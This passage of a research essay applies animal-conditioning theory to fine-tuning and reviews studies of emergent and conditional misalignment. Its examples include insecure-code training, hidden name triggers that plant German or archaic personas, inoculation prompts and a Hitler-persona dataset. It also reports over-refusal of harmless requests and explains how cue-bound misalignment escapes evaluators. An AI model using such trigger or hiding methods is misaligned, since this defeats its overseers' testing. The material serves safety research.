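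The unrewarded stimulus (S−) can lie on the dimension that the experimenter later tests, as a 950 Hz tone does when the test varies frequency, or off it, as silence does. Both kinds narrowed the generalization gradient, and the 950 Hz tone, which was close to the rewarded tone, narrowed it more. If fine-tuning works the same way, adding contrast data should make an update spread less far, and contrast examples close to the trained ones should limit the spread more than distant ones.

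### Why subtraction is not enough

The simplest explanation is that the S− subtracts some responding from stimuli similar to it. The tangent kernel lets us work out what this would do if training left all similarities unchanged. Suppose the kernel between two tones a distance *d* apart is

$$K(d) = 0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-d/10}.$$

The 0.9 comes from the light, the disc and the chamber, which are the same on every trial. Silence shares only these with a tone, so its kernel is 0.9 with any tone and also with itself. If a linear learner trains until it responds with strength 1 to S+ and 0 to S−, its response to any tone *x* is

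$$f(x) = a\,K(x, S^+) - b\,K(x, S^-),$$

where *a* and *b* take whatever values satisfy both requirements. When S− is silence, both equal 10. The shared 0.9 then cancels, which leaves a response of exp(−*d*/10). The table also gives the smallest change in the weights that fits each kind of training.

| Training | Response 10 units above S+ | Response far above S+ | Size of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
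| S+ only | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1 |
| S+ and silence | 0.37 | 0 | 3.2 |
| S+ and a tone 5 units below it | 0.66 | 0.46 | 3.6 |

Training with silence as the S− turns the learner's almost flat curve into a peaked one, as it did for the pigeons, because the learner has to stop responding to the chamber alone. With the nearby tone as the S−, the learner still responds a good deal on the side away from it, whereas the pigeons' curve was narrowest in this condition. Training with both silence and the nearby tone would only bring the two responses above S+ back to 0.37 and 0, the same as with silence alone. A kernel with a rounded top could also move the peak, but it would not narrow the curve on the side away from the S−.

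Jenkins and Harrison (1962), in *Generalization gradients of inhibition following auditory discrimination learning*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. To measure how an S− suppresses responding around it, they used a tone as S− and either white noise or silence as S+. This made every test tone equally far from S+, so differences in responding had to come from the S−. Suppression weakened too gradually as the pitch moved away from S− to explain why pecking became so concentrated around S+ after training with two neighbouring tones. Training with two tones therefore seems to have changed how much differences in pitch mattered to the birds, which amounts to changing the kernel.

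### Longer training

Longer training steepens the curve even without an S−. Hearst and Koresko (1968) trained pigeons to peck at a vertical line for two, four, seven or fourteen 50-minute sessions, then tested them with lines at nine orientations. After two sessions, the birds pecked about 50% more at the vertical line than at a horizontal one, and after fourteen they pecked more than three times as much at the vertical line as at the horizontal one.

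In *Stimulus Control in Pigeons After Extended Discriminative Training*, Yarczower and Curto followed birds for much longer. Ten pigeons got food when the disc was green but not when it showed a white vertical line on black, and thirteen control birds saw only the green disc. In tests after 1, 25 and 60 sessions, the curve for colour grew steeper with training and was steeper overall in the birds trained with the line.

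To measure how strongly the line suppressed pecking, Yarczower and Curto placed it on the green disc. After a single session, which included only five minutes with the line, it suppressed pecking more in the trained birds than in control birds that had not seen it before. This difference seemed to shrink with further training, even as the colour curve steepened. The result is tentative because the groups were small and repeated testing may have affected the groups differently, but it is hard to explain if an S− narrows the curve only by suppressing responses.

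Suppression can also become more specific with training. Farthing and Hearst (1968) found that the curve around an S− steepened with more training, and that only birds with at least four days of training showed a reliable slope.

For fine-tuning, these results suggest that a longer run on a mixture of trait and contrast data should make the trait more specific to its own prompts. The effect of a longer run on trait data alone is harder to predict. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment grew as training on insecure code continued, but they didn't measure a whole generalization curve at each step, so spillover could have increased everywhere while the curve became steeper.

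### When the S− is too close

A nearby S− can narrow the curve only if the animal learns to tell it from S+. In *Discrimination training affects stimulus generalization in mice during Pavlovian eyeblink conditioning*, Fiocchi, van Dorp and colleagues (2024) trained mice to blink at a 10 kHz tone by following it with a puff of air to the eye. Each group had a different S−, a tone of 4, 9 or 9.5 kHz. The mice had 105 trials a day with each of their two tones for 18 days.

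By the last day, mice with the 4 kHz S− blinked on 70% of S+ trials and 33% of S− trials. The 9 kHz group blinked on 66% and 56%, and the 9.5 kHz group on 67% and 51%. The 4 kHz group also had the steepest curve, with its blink rate falling from 73% at 10 kHz to 30% at 2 kHz. The other groups' rates fell by only 10 to 15 percentage points over the same range. The relation is reversed in the study's abstract, but the measurements show less generalization with the more distant S−.

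Each group had only six to eight mice, and the groups' curves differed significantly in how far the eyelid closed but not in how often the mice blinked. Sharper hearing for pitch in general does not easily explain the steeper curve, because the 4 kHz group still blinked at 20 kHz on 68% of trials. The curve narrowed mostly on the side of the S−, as subtraction would predict.

In fine-tuning, therefore, contrast data close to the S+ prompts should narrow spillover more than remote contrast data only if the model learns to show the trait on the S+ prompts but not on the contrast prompts. A developer can check whether the model has learned this before testing any distant prompts.

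### Mixing harmless data into the training set

Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with poisonous fish recipes is the closest match to the two-tone pigeon experiment, because the S+ and S− were both recipes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes, then asked the models the same kinds of questions with and without a reference to fish or the sea. GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture gave misaligned answers at these rates.

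| Question | With a fish or sea reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom on a trip | 8.7% | 0% |
| Making a quick buck | 4.3% | 0% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 1.4% | 0% |

Neither model gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, whatever the mixture. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because the model appears aligned unless the prompt contains a cue from the harmful training data. On a standard truthfulness test without such cues, the GPT-4o model did as well as it had before fine-tuning.

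They got a similar result with remote contrast data by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the models on Betley and colleagues' eight open questions, once as written and once with an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned, plain questions | Misaligned, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
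| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Dilution alone can't explain the low rates on plain questions. GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to these questions even when nine in ten training examples were insecure code, compared with 20% in Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code alone. The few conversations in the training data seem to have acted like the silence in the pigeon experiment. They removed the trait from prompts that had little in common with the training code, but had much less effect on prompts in the same format as the code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or scoring threshold can substantially shift misalignment rates for the same answers, but such a change is unlikely to eliminate a difference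 between 0.4% and 22%.

The trend was less regular on some questions. When asked what it would wish for, GPT-4o was less often misaligned at some high shares of insecure code than at a lower one, and this pattern held across six training runs at each of three shares. Adding clean data can thus strengthen a trait on a particular question, possibly because it changes which cue the trait attaches to. A forecast that only scales one curve up or down with the amount of contrast data would miss this effect.

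These experiments support the claim that contrast data narrow spillover, but they don't show that contrast data closer to the harmful data narrow it more. With 20% harmful data, GPT-4o gave fewer misaligned answers to prompts resembling the fish recipes than to prompts resembling the insecure code, as predicted. But the two datasets taught different traits, and the code-like prompts matched their training format much more closely than a question about a fishing trip matches a recipe. A fair comparison would use the same harmful examples and test prompts and change only the contrast data.

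### Harmless training afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem later might fine-tune again on harmless examples instead of mixing the data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. With all 10,000, misaligned answers to plain questions became very rare. In the code-like format, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for plain questions, and those answers came from two of the eight questions.

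Later training worked much better than mixing at comparable proportions. If this run used the original 6,000 coding tasks, insecure code made up about 38% of all its examples. Mixtures with 20% to 90% insecure code gave rates of 22% to 25% in the same format, more than 50 times this run's rate. A likely reason is that a mixture keeps rewarding insecure code, as discrimination training keeps rewarding S+, while later training does not. The model may have unlearned part of the trait. Checking how often it still wrote insecure code on coding tasks would show whether the trait had narrowed or faded.

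In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few harmless examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, largely because the harmless and harmful answers differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Contrast data can therefore work by teaching the model a superficial difference, and the trait may return when that difference is absent. A developer should match the two kinds of example in length and format, unless the trait is supposed to depend on them.

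### Inoculation prompts

Another way to limit spillover is to use an inoculation prompt, an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected. It is included during training and left out when the model is in use. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example. The models later gave misaligned answers under that instruction, but also under harmless ones, such as an instruction to be a direct, honest assistant. The harmless instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

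They also tried inoculation on a dataset that gives a model the persona of Hitler. It contains 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when a test question had the same unusual format as the 90 training questions. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this nearly eliminated the persona when the models were tested without an instruction, but the rate rose to almost 100% when the training instruction was included.

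Related instructions also brought the persona back at substantial rates, even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. So similar wording seems to have mattered more than similar meaning. But results varied widely between runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only instructions very close to the original had this effect.

The inoculation prompt in the insecure-code experiment was present in every training example, just as the 1,000 Hz tone was always present for the pigeons with the flat curve. Yet the prompt gained a lot of control over the model, while the tone's pitch gained almost none over pecking. The model probably had an advantage over the pigeons because earlier training had already made its answers depend on instructions like this. A cue that already affects the model's behavior may therefore gain control without an S−.

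Spillover also depended on how improbable the training answers were to the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on another dataset of confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 itself under the inoculation prompt or by Qwen3-32B. After training on its own answers, it was misaligned 11.6% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt, and never under a harmless variant or one with the opposite meaning. After training on Qwen's answers, the rate under the exact prompt was 21.6%. In experiments with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, conditional misalignment rose as the training answers became less probable to the model. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the effects of training on surprising texts spread further.

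### Why training prefers the broad solution

If a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly harmful, it is puzzling that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce this result. Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (ICLR 2026). They trained models that gave bad medical advice but remained mostly well behaved on other subjects by adding a penalty that grew with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities on those other subjects had moved from the original model's.

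A penalty on changes to the model's outputs on other subjects serves the same purpose as contrast data, with the original model's answers as the targets. Awasthi and colleagues instead penalized changes to the weights, which makes an update smaller but does not steer it away from directions that affect other prompts. An output penalty can steer it away, because the weights can still move in any direction that doesn't change the answers on other subjects.

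Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow solution with the broad one that ordinary training finds. The broad solution reached a lower loss for the same size of change to the model, and random disturbances damaged it less. It also affected the model's predictions on pretraining text more, which suggests that pretraining had already given the model a general direction for harmful behaviour that fine-tuning could reuse.

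The worked example with tones shows why a narrow solution can require a larger change. The learner needed a weight change of size 1 to respond to S+, but one of size 3.6 to respond to S+ and not to the nearby tone, because it had to cancel almost everything the two tones had in common. Gradient descent in a linear model finds the smallest change that fits the data, so without an S− it doesn't make the larger one. Fine-tuning a language model isn't linear, but small changes are still easier to reach.

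*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* adds some indirect support. Its experiments varied the learning schedule on one narrow dataset to look for a different solution, but no strong run had better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss. Changing the pace of training was evidently not enough there. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the reason narrow data generalize so broadly as contested. A preference for efficient solutions can't be the whole answer, because it doesn't explain why pretraining made harmful medical advice and harmful politics part of one direction.

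### Over-refusal

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals can spread to harmless requests that look similar, such as asking how to kill a Python process. This is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reproduced it in three small open models by fine-tuning them on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The models then refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

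The 20,000 ordinary instructions served as contrast data, but they were far from the harmful requests and did not keep refusals from spreading to the requests most similar to those. The tangent kernel between harmful and harmful-sounding requests was high before training and stayed fairly stable throughout, so updates that made the model refuse one kind also made it more likely to refuse the other. Refusals became somewhat more likely even for ordinary requests. In one model, the probability of refusal for the ordinary example that the researchers followed was about 10% during the early and middle parts of training.

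An obvious remedy is to add near contrast data, meaning requests that only sound harmful, paired with helpful answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* compared this with contrastive refinement, which changes the model's representations before safety training teaches it to refuse. The researchers took 250 requests that only sounded harmful and 500 harmful ones, and trained the model to separate the two kinds in its activations at a middle layer while keeping the later layers fixed.

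The table shows the share of harmful-sounding requests that each model answered, averaged across four benchmarks. It leaves out a fifth benchmark, XSTest, because some of the methods used its prompts in training.

| Model | Ordinary safety training | With near contrast data | With contrastive refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.5% | 77.5% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
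| LLaMA-3-8B | 81.8% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

Refinement did not make the models much less safe. The smallest model responded safely to 81% of harmful requests after refinement, compared with 72% after ordinary safety training, while the share fell by one or two percentage points in the other models. Refinement also substantially reduced the kernel between harmful and harmful-sounding requests, as intended. However, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

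The effect of near contrast data may have been weaker than expected from the pigeons because the models, much like the mice with an S− of 9 or 9.5 kHz, had not fully learned the discrimination. The models given these data answered only 74% to 84% of the XSTest prompts, even though the contrast data came from those prompts. The contrast data were also a small part of the training set. With contrastive refinement, the models answered 93% to 98% of the same prompts.

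Earlier training can make a hard discrimination easier for animals too. *Attention & Categorization* describes an experiment by Marsh in which learning an easy colour discrimination helped animals with a harder one, while learning to discriminate brightness did not. Contrastive refinement similarly trains the model on the relevant difference before its refusals depend on that difference. Its success is good evidence that changing the kernel can narrow spillover, although the researchers tested only fairly small models and one trait.

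### Safer, or only harder to see

A model with a narrower curve is safer in the sense that it gives fewer misaligned answers overall. If Dubiński and colleagues' rates for the 20% mixture applied to all of GPT-4o's conversations, and 1% of those conversations used the code-like format, at most about 0.6% of answers would be misaligned. The figure for the model trained only on insecure code would be about 20%. Dubiński and colleagues also report that their interventions often lowered the rate even when a cue was present.

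But the advantage shrinks if people mostly use the model for the kind of task it was fine-tuned on. A company that fine-tunes a coding assistant will see a lot of code-like prompts. If half of all conversations had that format, the same calculation would give a rate of about 11%.

A narrow trait is also much easier to miss. If a model gives misaligned answers to 20% of all questions, a test of ten questions has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If it misbehaves only in the code-like format, 22% of the time, and one prompt in 10,000 has this format, a test of 1,000 random prompts has only about a 2% chance of finding one. A developer who measured spillover on ordinary questions before and after adding contrast data would see the rate fall to zero and might wrongly conclude that the trait was gone.

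The narrower curve is therefore a net improvement mainly if the developer knows where the trait came from. Someone who knows that the training set contained insecure code can test prompts with Python templates, and someone worried about over-refusal can use existing collections of harmful-sounding requests. But in large training sets, harmful examples may get in by accident or through an attacker, and the surrounding harmless data will act as contrast data even if nobody intended it to. An evaluator who has the model but not its training data would have to guess the cue.

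## Cue competition: which feature the learned response attaches to

Training prompts usually have several features in common, so an evaluator who has to guess which one cues a model's response would benefit from a theory of which features learned responses attach to. The same ambiguity arises in animal conditioning when several cues come before food. The usual result is cue competition, in which one cue gains control of the response at another's expense.

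### Four findings from conditioning

Pavlov described overshadowing. When food follows a strong and a weak cue presented together, the animal later responds well to the strong cue alone but hardly at all to the weak one, even though it can learn to respond to the weak cue when that cue is trained alone.

Leon Kamin reported blocking in the late 1960s. Rats first learned that a noise came before a shock. Kamin then presented a light together with the noise before the shock. The rats later showed little fear of the light alone, whereas rats that had skipped the first stage did fear it. The light had come before the shock equally often in both groups, so pairing a cue with an outcome is not enough for learning.

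Wagner, Logan, Haberlandt and Price demonstrated relative validity in 1968. Every trial presented a cue X together with either A or B, and half of all trials ended in reward. In one group, reward followed every trial with A and none with B. In the other, it followed half of the A trials and half of the B trials. X was rewarded equally often in both groups, but animals responded to it less in the first, where A was the better predictor.

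In a feature-positive discrimination, food follows A and X together but not A alone, so X is the only useful cue. Jenkins and Sainsbury found in 1969 that pigeons learned this easily and tended to peck at the distinguishing feature. When the feature marked the unrewarded display instead, many birds kept pecking at both displays. Jenkins and Harrison's training with a tone and silence was also feature-positive, with the lit chamber as A and the tone as X.

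### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a single rule for such results. On each trial, the strength *V* of every cue that is present changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,(\lambda - \textstyle\sum V).$$

Here λ is the total strength the outcome can support, which we can set to 1 for reward and 0 for no reward. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, α is a cue's salience, and β is a learning rate. Cues compete because the same error, λ − ΣV, updates all their strengths. In Kamin's experiment, the noise already had a strength near 1 when the light appeared, so the error was near zero and the light gained almost no strength.

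In this example of overshadowing, A has a salience of 0.5, X has a salience of 0.1, and β = 1. If reward always follows A and X together, their strengths grow as follows.

| Rewarded trials | A | X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Many | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1 |

A gains five times as much as X on every trial, so it ends with five sixths of the total.

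Now suppose that an unrewarded trial with A alone follows each rewarded trial. This trial halves A's strength and leaves X unchanged, because X is absent. The next rewarded trial therefore starts with a larger error, which strengthens both A and X. After ten such pairs of trials, A is at 0.18 and X at 0.51. After fifty, they are at 0.01 and 0.96. Eventually A goes to 0 and X to 1, which is six times the strength X would reach without the unrewarded trials.

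The rule is gradient descent on squared error. Give each cue an input strength *s_i* and a weight *w_i*, so that *V_i* = *s_i w_i*. The loss is ½(λ − ΣV)², and one gradient step changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, s_i\,(\lambda - \textstyle\sum V).$$

Multiplying both sides by *s_i* gives the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with *s_i*² as the salience and η as β, so a linear model with squared loss has to show both overshadowing and blocking. The tangent kernel is 0.6 between the compound and itself and 0.5 between the compound and A alone, so the one-step rule gives A the same five sixths.

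Relative validity is harder to derive. If β is the same for reward and no reward and the three cues are equally salient, X ends at 1/3 in both groups. The usual fix is to assume animals learn faster from reward than from its absence. If β is twice as large for reward, X ends at about 0.44 in the group where A and B are uninformative and at 0.33 in the other. Ordinary fine-tuning uses one learning rate for all examples, so this finding is a less certain guide to language models than the other three.

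### Contrast data that strengthen a trait

The feature-positive calculation predicts that, in fine-tuning, examples with neither the trait nor a certain feature will make the trait *stronger* when that feature is present. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in several settings where the trait examples shared a marker, usually the user name Michael, that the contrast examples lacked.

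In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but number sequences can pass on a trait from the model that wrote them. Another copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

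With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate rose and then fell as the share of trait examples increased. It was 0% with no trait examples, peaked at 58.7% when they made up 30% of the data, and returned to 0% when they made up all of it. A second set of runs reached only 36.7% with 30% trait examples, so the height of the peak is less certain than the overall rise and fall.

Extra training does not explain the increase. Training on the 5,000 lists alone, for as many steps as the largest mixture, still produced no German answers. Removing the names from all the examples also eliminated the effect in all nine settings, including some with rates above 90%.

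The effect also occurs without a hidden signal in the text. Clarke and colleagues used archaic American bird names, which can lead some models to adopt a 19th-century persona. After training on 600 examples in which requests from Michael were answered with archaic names, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. Adding 20,000 requests from James and Alice, answered with names still in use, raised this to 71.9%, while the rate for James and Alice stayed below about 6%. The model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 of a second model's answers that the judge had counted as showing the persona, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. But most of the others contained archaic fragments, which appeared only in answers to Michael, so the name still controlled what the model wrote.

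The third case was a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its training data included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label "7", as well as correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. It then labelled 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 if they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%. With or without the added images, the network almost always labelled patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, so the added images changed how far the response spread to other digits, not whether the network learned it.

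The choice of contrast data mattered a lot. The table shows how often answers to Michael used the 19th-century persona. In the first three rows, 200 of the 5,000 training examples had archaic names. The last row comes from separate runs with various numbers of examples.

| Contrast examples | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4b-it |
|---|---|---|
| Modern names for the same birds | 60.1% | 74.3% |
| Names from the same old book, still in use | 39.8% | 32.0% |
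| Other modern bird names | 41.0% | 45.7% |
| General instructions | at most 0.5% | at most 0.5% |

The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives a reason for the last row. Contrast examples weaken A only if they contain it, and general instructions don't ask for a bird. Replacing all the ordinary number lists with general instructions likewise eliminated the German answers. Replacing half of the lists lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions.

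### A formula for the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain these curves with a small regression model, and they cite Rescorla and Wagner for a similar idea. Let *t* be the part of the trait that comes to depend on the task, such as continuing a list, and *g* the part that comes to depend on the marker. Each of the *n_p* trait examples contains both and should show the whole trait, so *t* + *g* should be 1. Each of the *n_c* contrast examples contains only the task and should show none of it. Leaving out noise, training minimizes

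$$n_p(1-t-g)^2 + q\,n_c\,t^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,g^2.$$

The number *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the contrast task matches the trait task. The last two terms penalize changes to the original model. A name is a small part of the prompt, so the weights have to change more before it affects the answer, and *c* is therefore much larger than *a*. At the minimum, both slopes are zero, which gives

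$$n_p(1-t-g) = (a+q\,n_c)\,t = c\,g.$$

So *t* equals *cg*/(*a* + *qn_c*), and the part of the trait still missing, 1 − *t* − *g*, equals *cg*/*n_p*. Together with *g*, these add up to 1. Solving for *g*, which Clarke and colleagues call *L*, gives

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

An ordinary question from Michael contains the marker but not the task, so *L* is the share of the trait that should appear in the answer. *L* takes the following values with 5,000 trait examples and Clarke and colleagues' illustrative constants, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500.

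| Contrast examples | *q* = 1 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Without contrast data, *L* cannot exceed *a*/(*a* + *c*), or about 0.03. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the same share to a cue competing with one 30 times as salient. With unlimited contrast data, *L* approaches 1/(1 + *c*/*n_p*), which is 0.77 here, so a model still needs enough trait examples.

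Measurements inside two of the fine-tuned models support this explanation. Clarke and colleagues found that an instruction to answer in German moves the activations 736 units in a particular direction. Training on trait examples alone moved the activations only 100 units in that direction for prompts from Michael and 51 for prompts from others, too little to change the language of the answers. Training on the mixture moved them 600 units in that direction for Michael, but almost at right angles to it for other names.

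The formula's fit is weaker evidence than it may look, because *L* is not a percentage of answers and the constants are free, so the experiments mostly test the shape of the curve. The shape also raises a problem. Clarke and colleagues show that, for a training set of fixed size, *L* should peak when trait examples make up a fraction √*q*/(1 + √*q*) of the data. The German peak at 30% implies a *q* of about 0.18. For the bird names, Gemma-3-4b-it's persona rate was highest at 8% and 15%. This implies a *q* of about 0.03 or less, which seems too low for contrast examples that made the same requests as the trait examples.

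When trained on lists from the German-speaking model alone, Gemma-3-4b-it reached a rate of 26% with 50,000 lists and 100% with 200,000, but only for Michael. The formula also rules this out, since it predicts that *L* stays near zero however many lists there are. The Rescorla–Wagner rule has the same limit.

The formula also leaves out the optimizer. Gemma-3-4b-it never answered in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of a version of Adam, even with contrast data. In the bird-name experiment, plain gradient descent gave Qwen3-8B a weak persona for every user, at 8.8% for Michael and 10.1% for the others. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that these runs may have been too short. But Adam's nearly equal early steps help weak cues, which is also a reason to expect the two optimizers to give different results. In the overshadowing example, equal steps for both weights would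 raise X's share from 0.17 to 0.31.

### Supplying a competing cue

Contrast data strengthen a marker by weakening its competitors. A developer can also add a competitor so strong that the other cues gain little control over the response, which is how inoculation prompts seem to work. Two groups published the method in October 2025 under the same main title.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and capital letters. The model then used both on unrelated prompts. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out afterwards, the model answered in English but still often in capitals. An instruction to capitalize removed the capitals and left the Spanish.

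This looks like blocking. If the instruction alone gives Spanish a strength of 0.9 before training, the error is only 0.1, so the other cues can gain at most 0.1 between them. The error for capitals is as large as before, so the model still learns them.

Overshadowing would be a weaker explanation, because it predicts that any noticeable addition to the prompt should help. Tan and colleagues tested this with insecure code. An arbitrary marker in every example did not prevent misalignment, and neither did an instruction that closely resembled an effective one but did not mention the bad behaviour. These results count against the simple prediction that adding another reliable cue, such as a fixed phrase, will reduce what the model learns about the others. At least in this case, the added cue had to describe the trait.

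Another of their experiments is close to Kamin's two-stage design. They first taught the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalized Spanish with one of these prompts. "You are Bob" reduced the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals. Tan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

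Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, derived a formula for the change in a trait on prompts without the instruction:

$$\Delta T = k\,(T^* - T_s).$$

*T** is the level of the trait that training rewards, and *T_s* is the level that the instruction already produces before training. The factor *k* is the share of the change that remains without the instruction. The bracket has the same form as λ − ΣV. In tests on GPT-4.1 mini, *k* was close to 1 for most traits. Wichers and colleagues also report a case in which the instruction produced more of the trait than the training answers contained, so training reduced it. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the same effect in animals when two cues that each predict food appear together. Their combined strength exceeds λ, so both lose strength even though the food still comes.

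The formula suggests choosing an instruction by measuring how strongly each candidate produces the trait before training, which takes little compute. Across four settings, this measure correlated with the instruction's later success at 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. The highest correlation came from restaurant reviews in which a mention of the ambience always went with a good rating. Stating this pattern in the training prompts kept the model from relying on it later.

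The measure failed in a fifth setting, where Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, a model without instruction training, on code written only to pass one visible test. None of their instructions produced such code before training, so blocking should have been impossible, yet these instructions worked much better than unrelated ones. Perhaps the model learned early in training to connect the instruction with the code, and then learned less about other cues. That would be overshadowing by a cue that is easy to learn because of its meaning, a kind of salience the rule cannot predict.

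An instruction can also block the learning of a trait the developer wants. When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on empathetic and playful answers, an instruction to be playful prevented the model from learning either trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the instruction had already reduced the error for both.

### Changing how well the instruction predicts the trait

If an inoculation prompt accompanies every training example, nothing in the data separates the prompt from the cues around it. The undesired trait can therefore reappear under other instructions, as it did in the models that Dubiński and colleagues tested. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tried to prevent this with stratified inoculation. This method takes a small set of examples that have the desired trait but not the undesired one, and pairs them with varied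 prompts that do not request the undesired trait. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt.

In terms of relative validity, this makes the inoculation prompt a better predictor of the undesired trait and every other cue a worse one. In one of six settings, the desired trait was answering in French and the undesired one was writing in capitals. The clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them to make up 25% of training. In all six settings, models showed the undesired trait less often than after ordinary inoculation when prompts did not request it, and on average they kept more of the desired trait. Ordinary inoculation still did worse when the researchers repeated the same clean examples equally often, so changing the prompts itself helped.

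Mistakenly putting examples with the undesired trait under the varied prompts made the trait spread much more, but mistakenly putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt hardly affected its spread. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts both results. An undesired answer without the instruction produces a large error that changes the remaining cues, while a clean answer with the instruction mainly weakens the instruction's association with the trait.

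Dymkiewicz and colleagues used this second kind of "mistake" deliberately to lower the validity of the inoculation prompt. When they replaced up to half of the undesired answers under that prompt with clean ones, the trait appeared there less often, roughly in proportion to the share replaced. Under the rule, a cue rewarded on half its trials also settles at about half strength if β is constant. But any model that learns the frequencies in its data would do much the same, so this is only weak evidence for the rule. The method also leaves the trait fairly easy to produce on request.

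### The order of the training data

The rule predicts that the same examples can have quite different effects when their order changes. The table uses the saliences from the overshadowing example and assumes that each stage has enough trials for learning to finish.

| Training | A alone | X alone | A and X together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded AX only | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Unrewarded A, then rewarded AX | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1 |
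| Rewarded AX, then unrewarded A | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Both kinds mixed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Contrast data should therefore give X control over the trait only when they are mixed with the trait data. If they come afterwards, they remove most of the trait but leave X as weak as before. This could explain why Dubiński and colleagues got much better results from training on harmless data after insecure code than from mixing the two.

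Animals do not always follow the third row. In some experiments, presenting A without reward after training on AX strengthened the response to X, although X was absent from the second stage. Rewarding A on its own can also weaken the response to X. Both effects are forms of retrospective revaluation, which the original rule cannot produce because it changes responses only to cues that are present. One explanation is that the cues compete at the test, when the animal compares X with what it now expects from A. Another is that the animal recalls the earlier trials while learning about A, which effectively mixes the two stages.

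If fine-tuned models showed retrospective revaluation, harmless training could strengthen the response to a hidden marker long after training on the trait data had ended. Dubiński and colleagues found a low rate of misalignment after later training, which is some evidence against a large effect, at least for the code-like format. Ordinary fine-tuning also doesn't return to earlier examples unless a developer includes them again. But training on a prompt without X can still change the response to X through the tangent kernel.

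The second row may be wrong for animals too. They often learn slowly about a cue they have repeatedly met without consequences, an effect called latent inhibition. If models behaved similarly, giving the contrast data first would reduce A's advantage. Under the rule, giving that data first has no effect because A's strength is already zero.

### Combinations of cues

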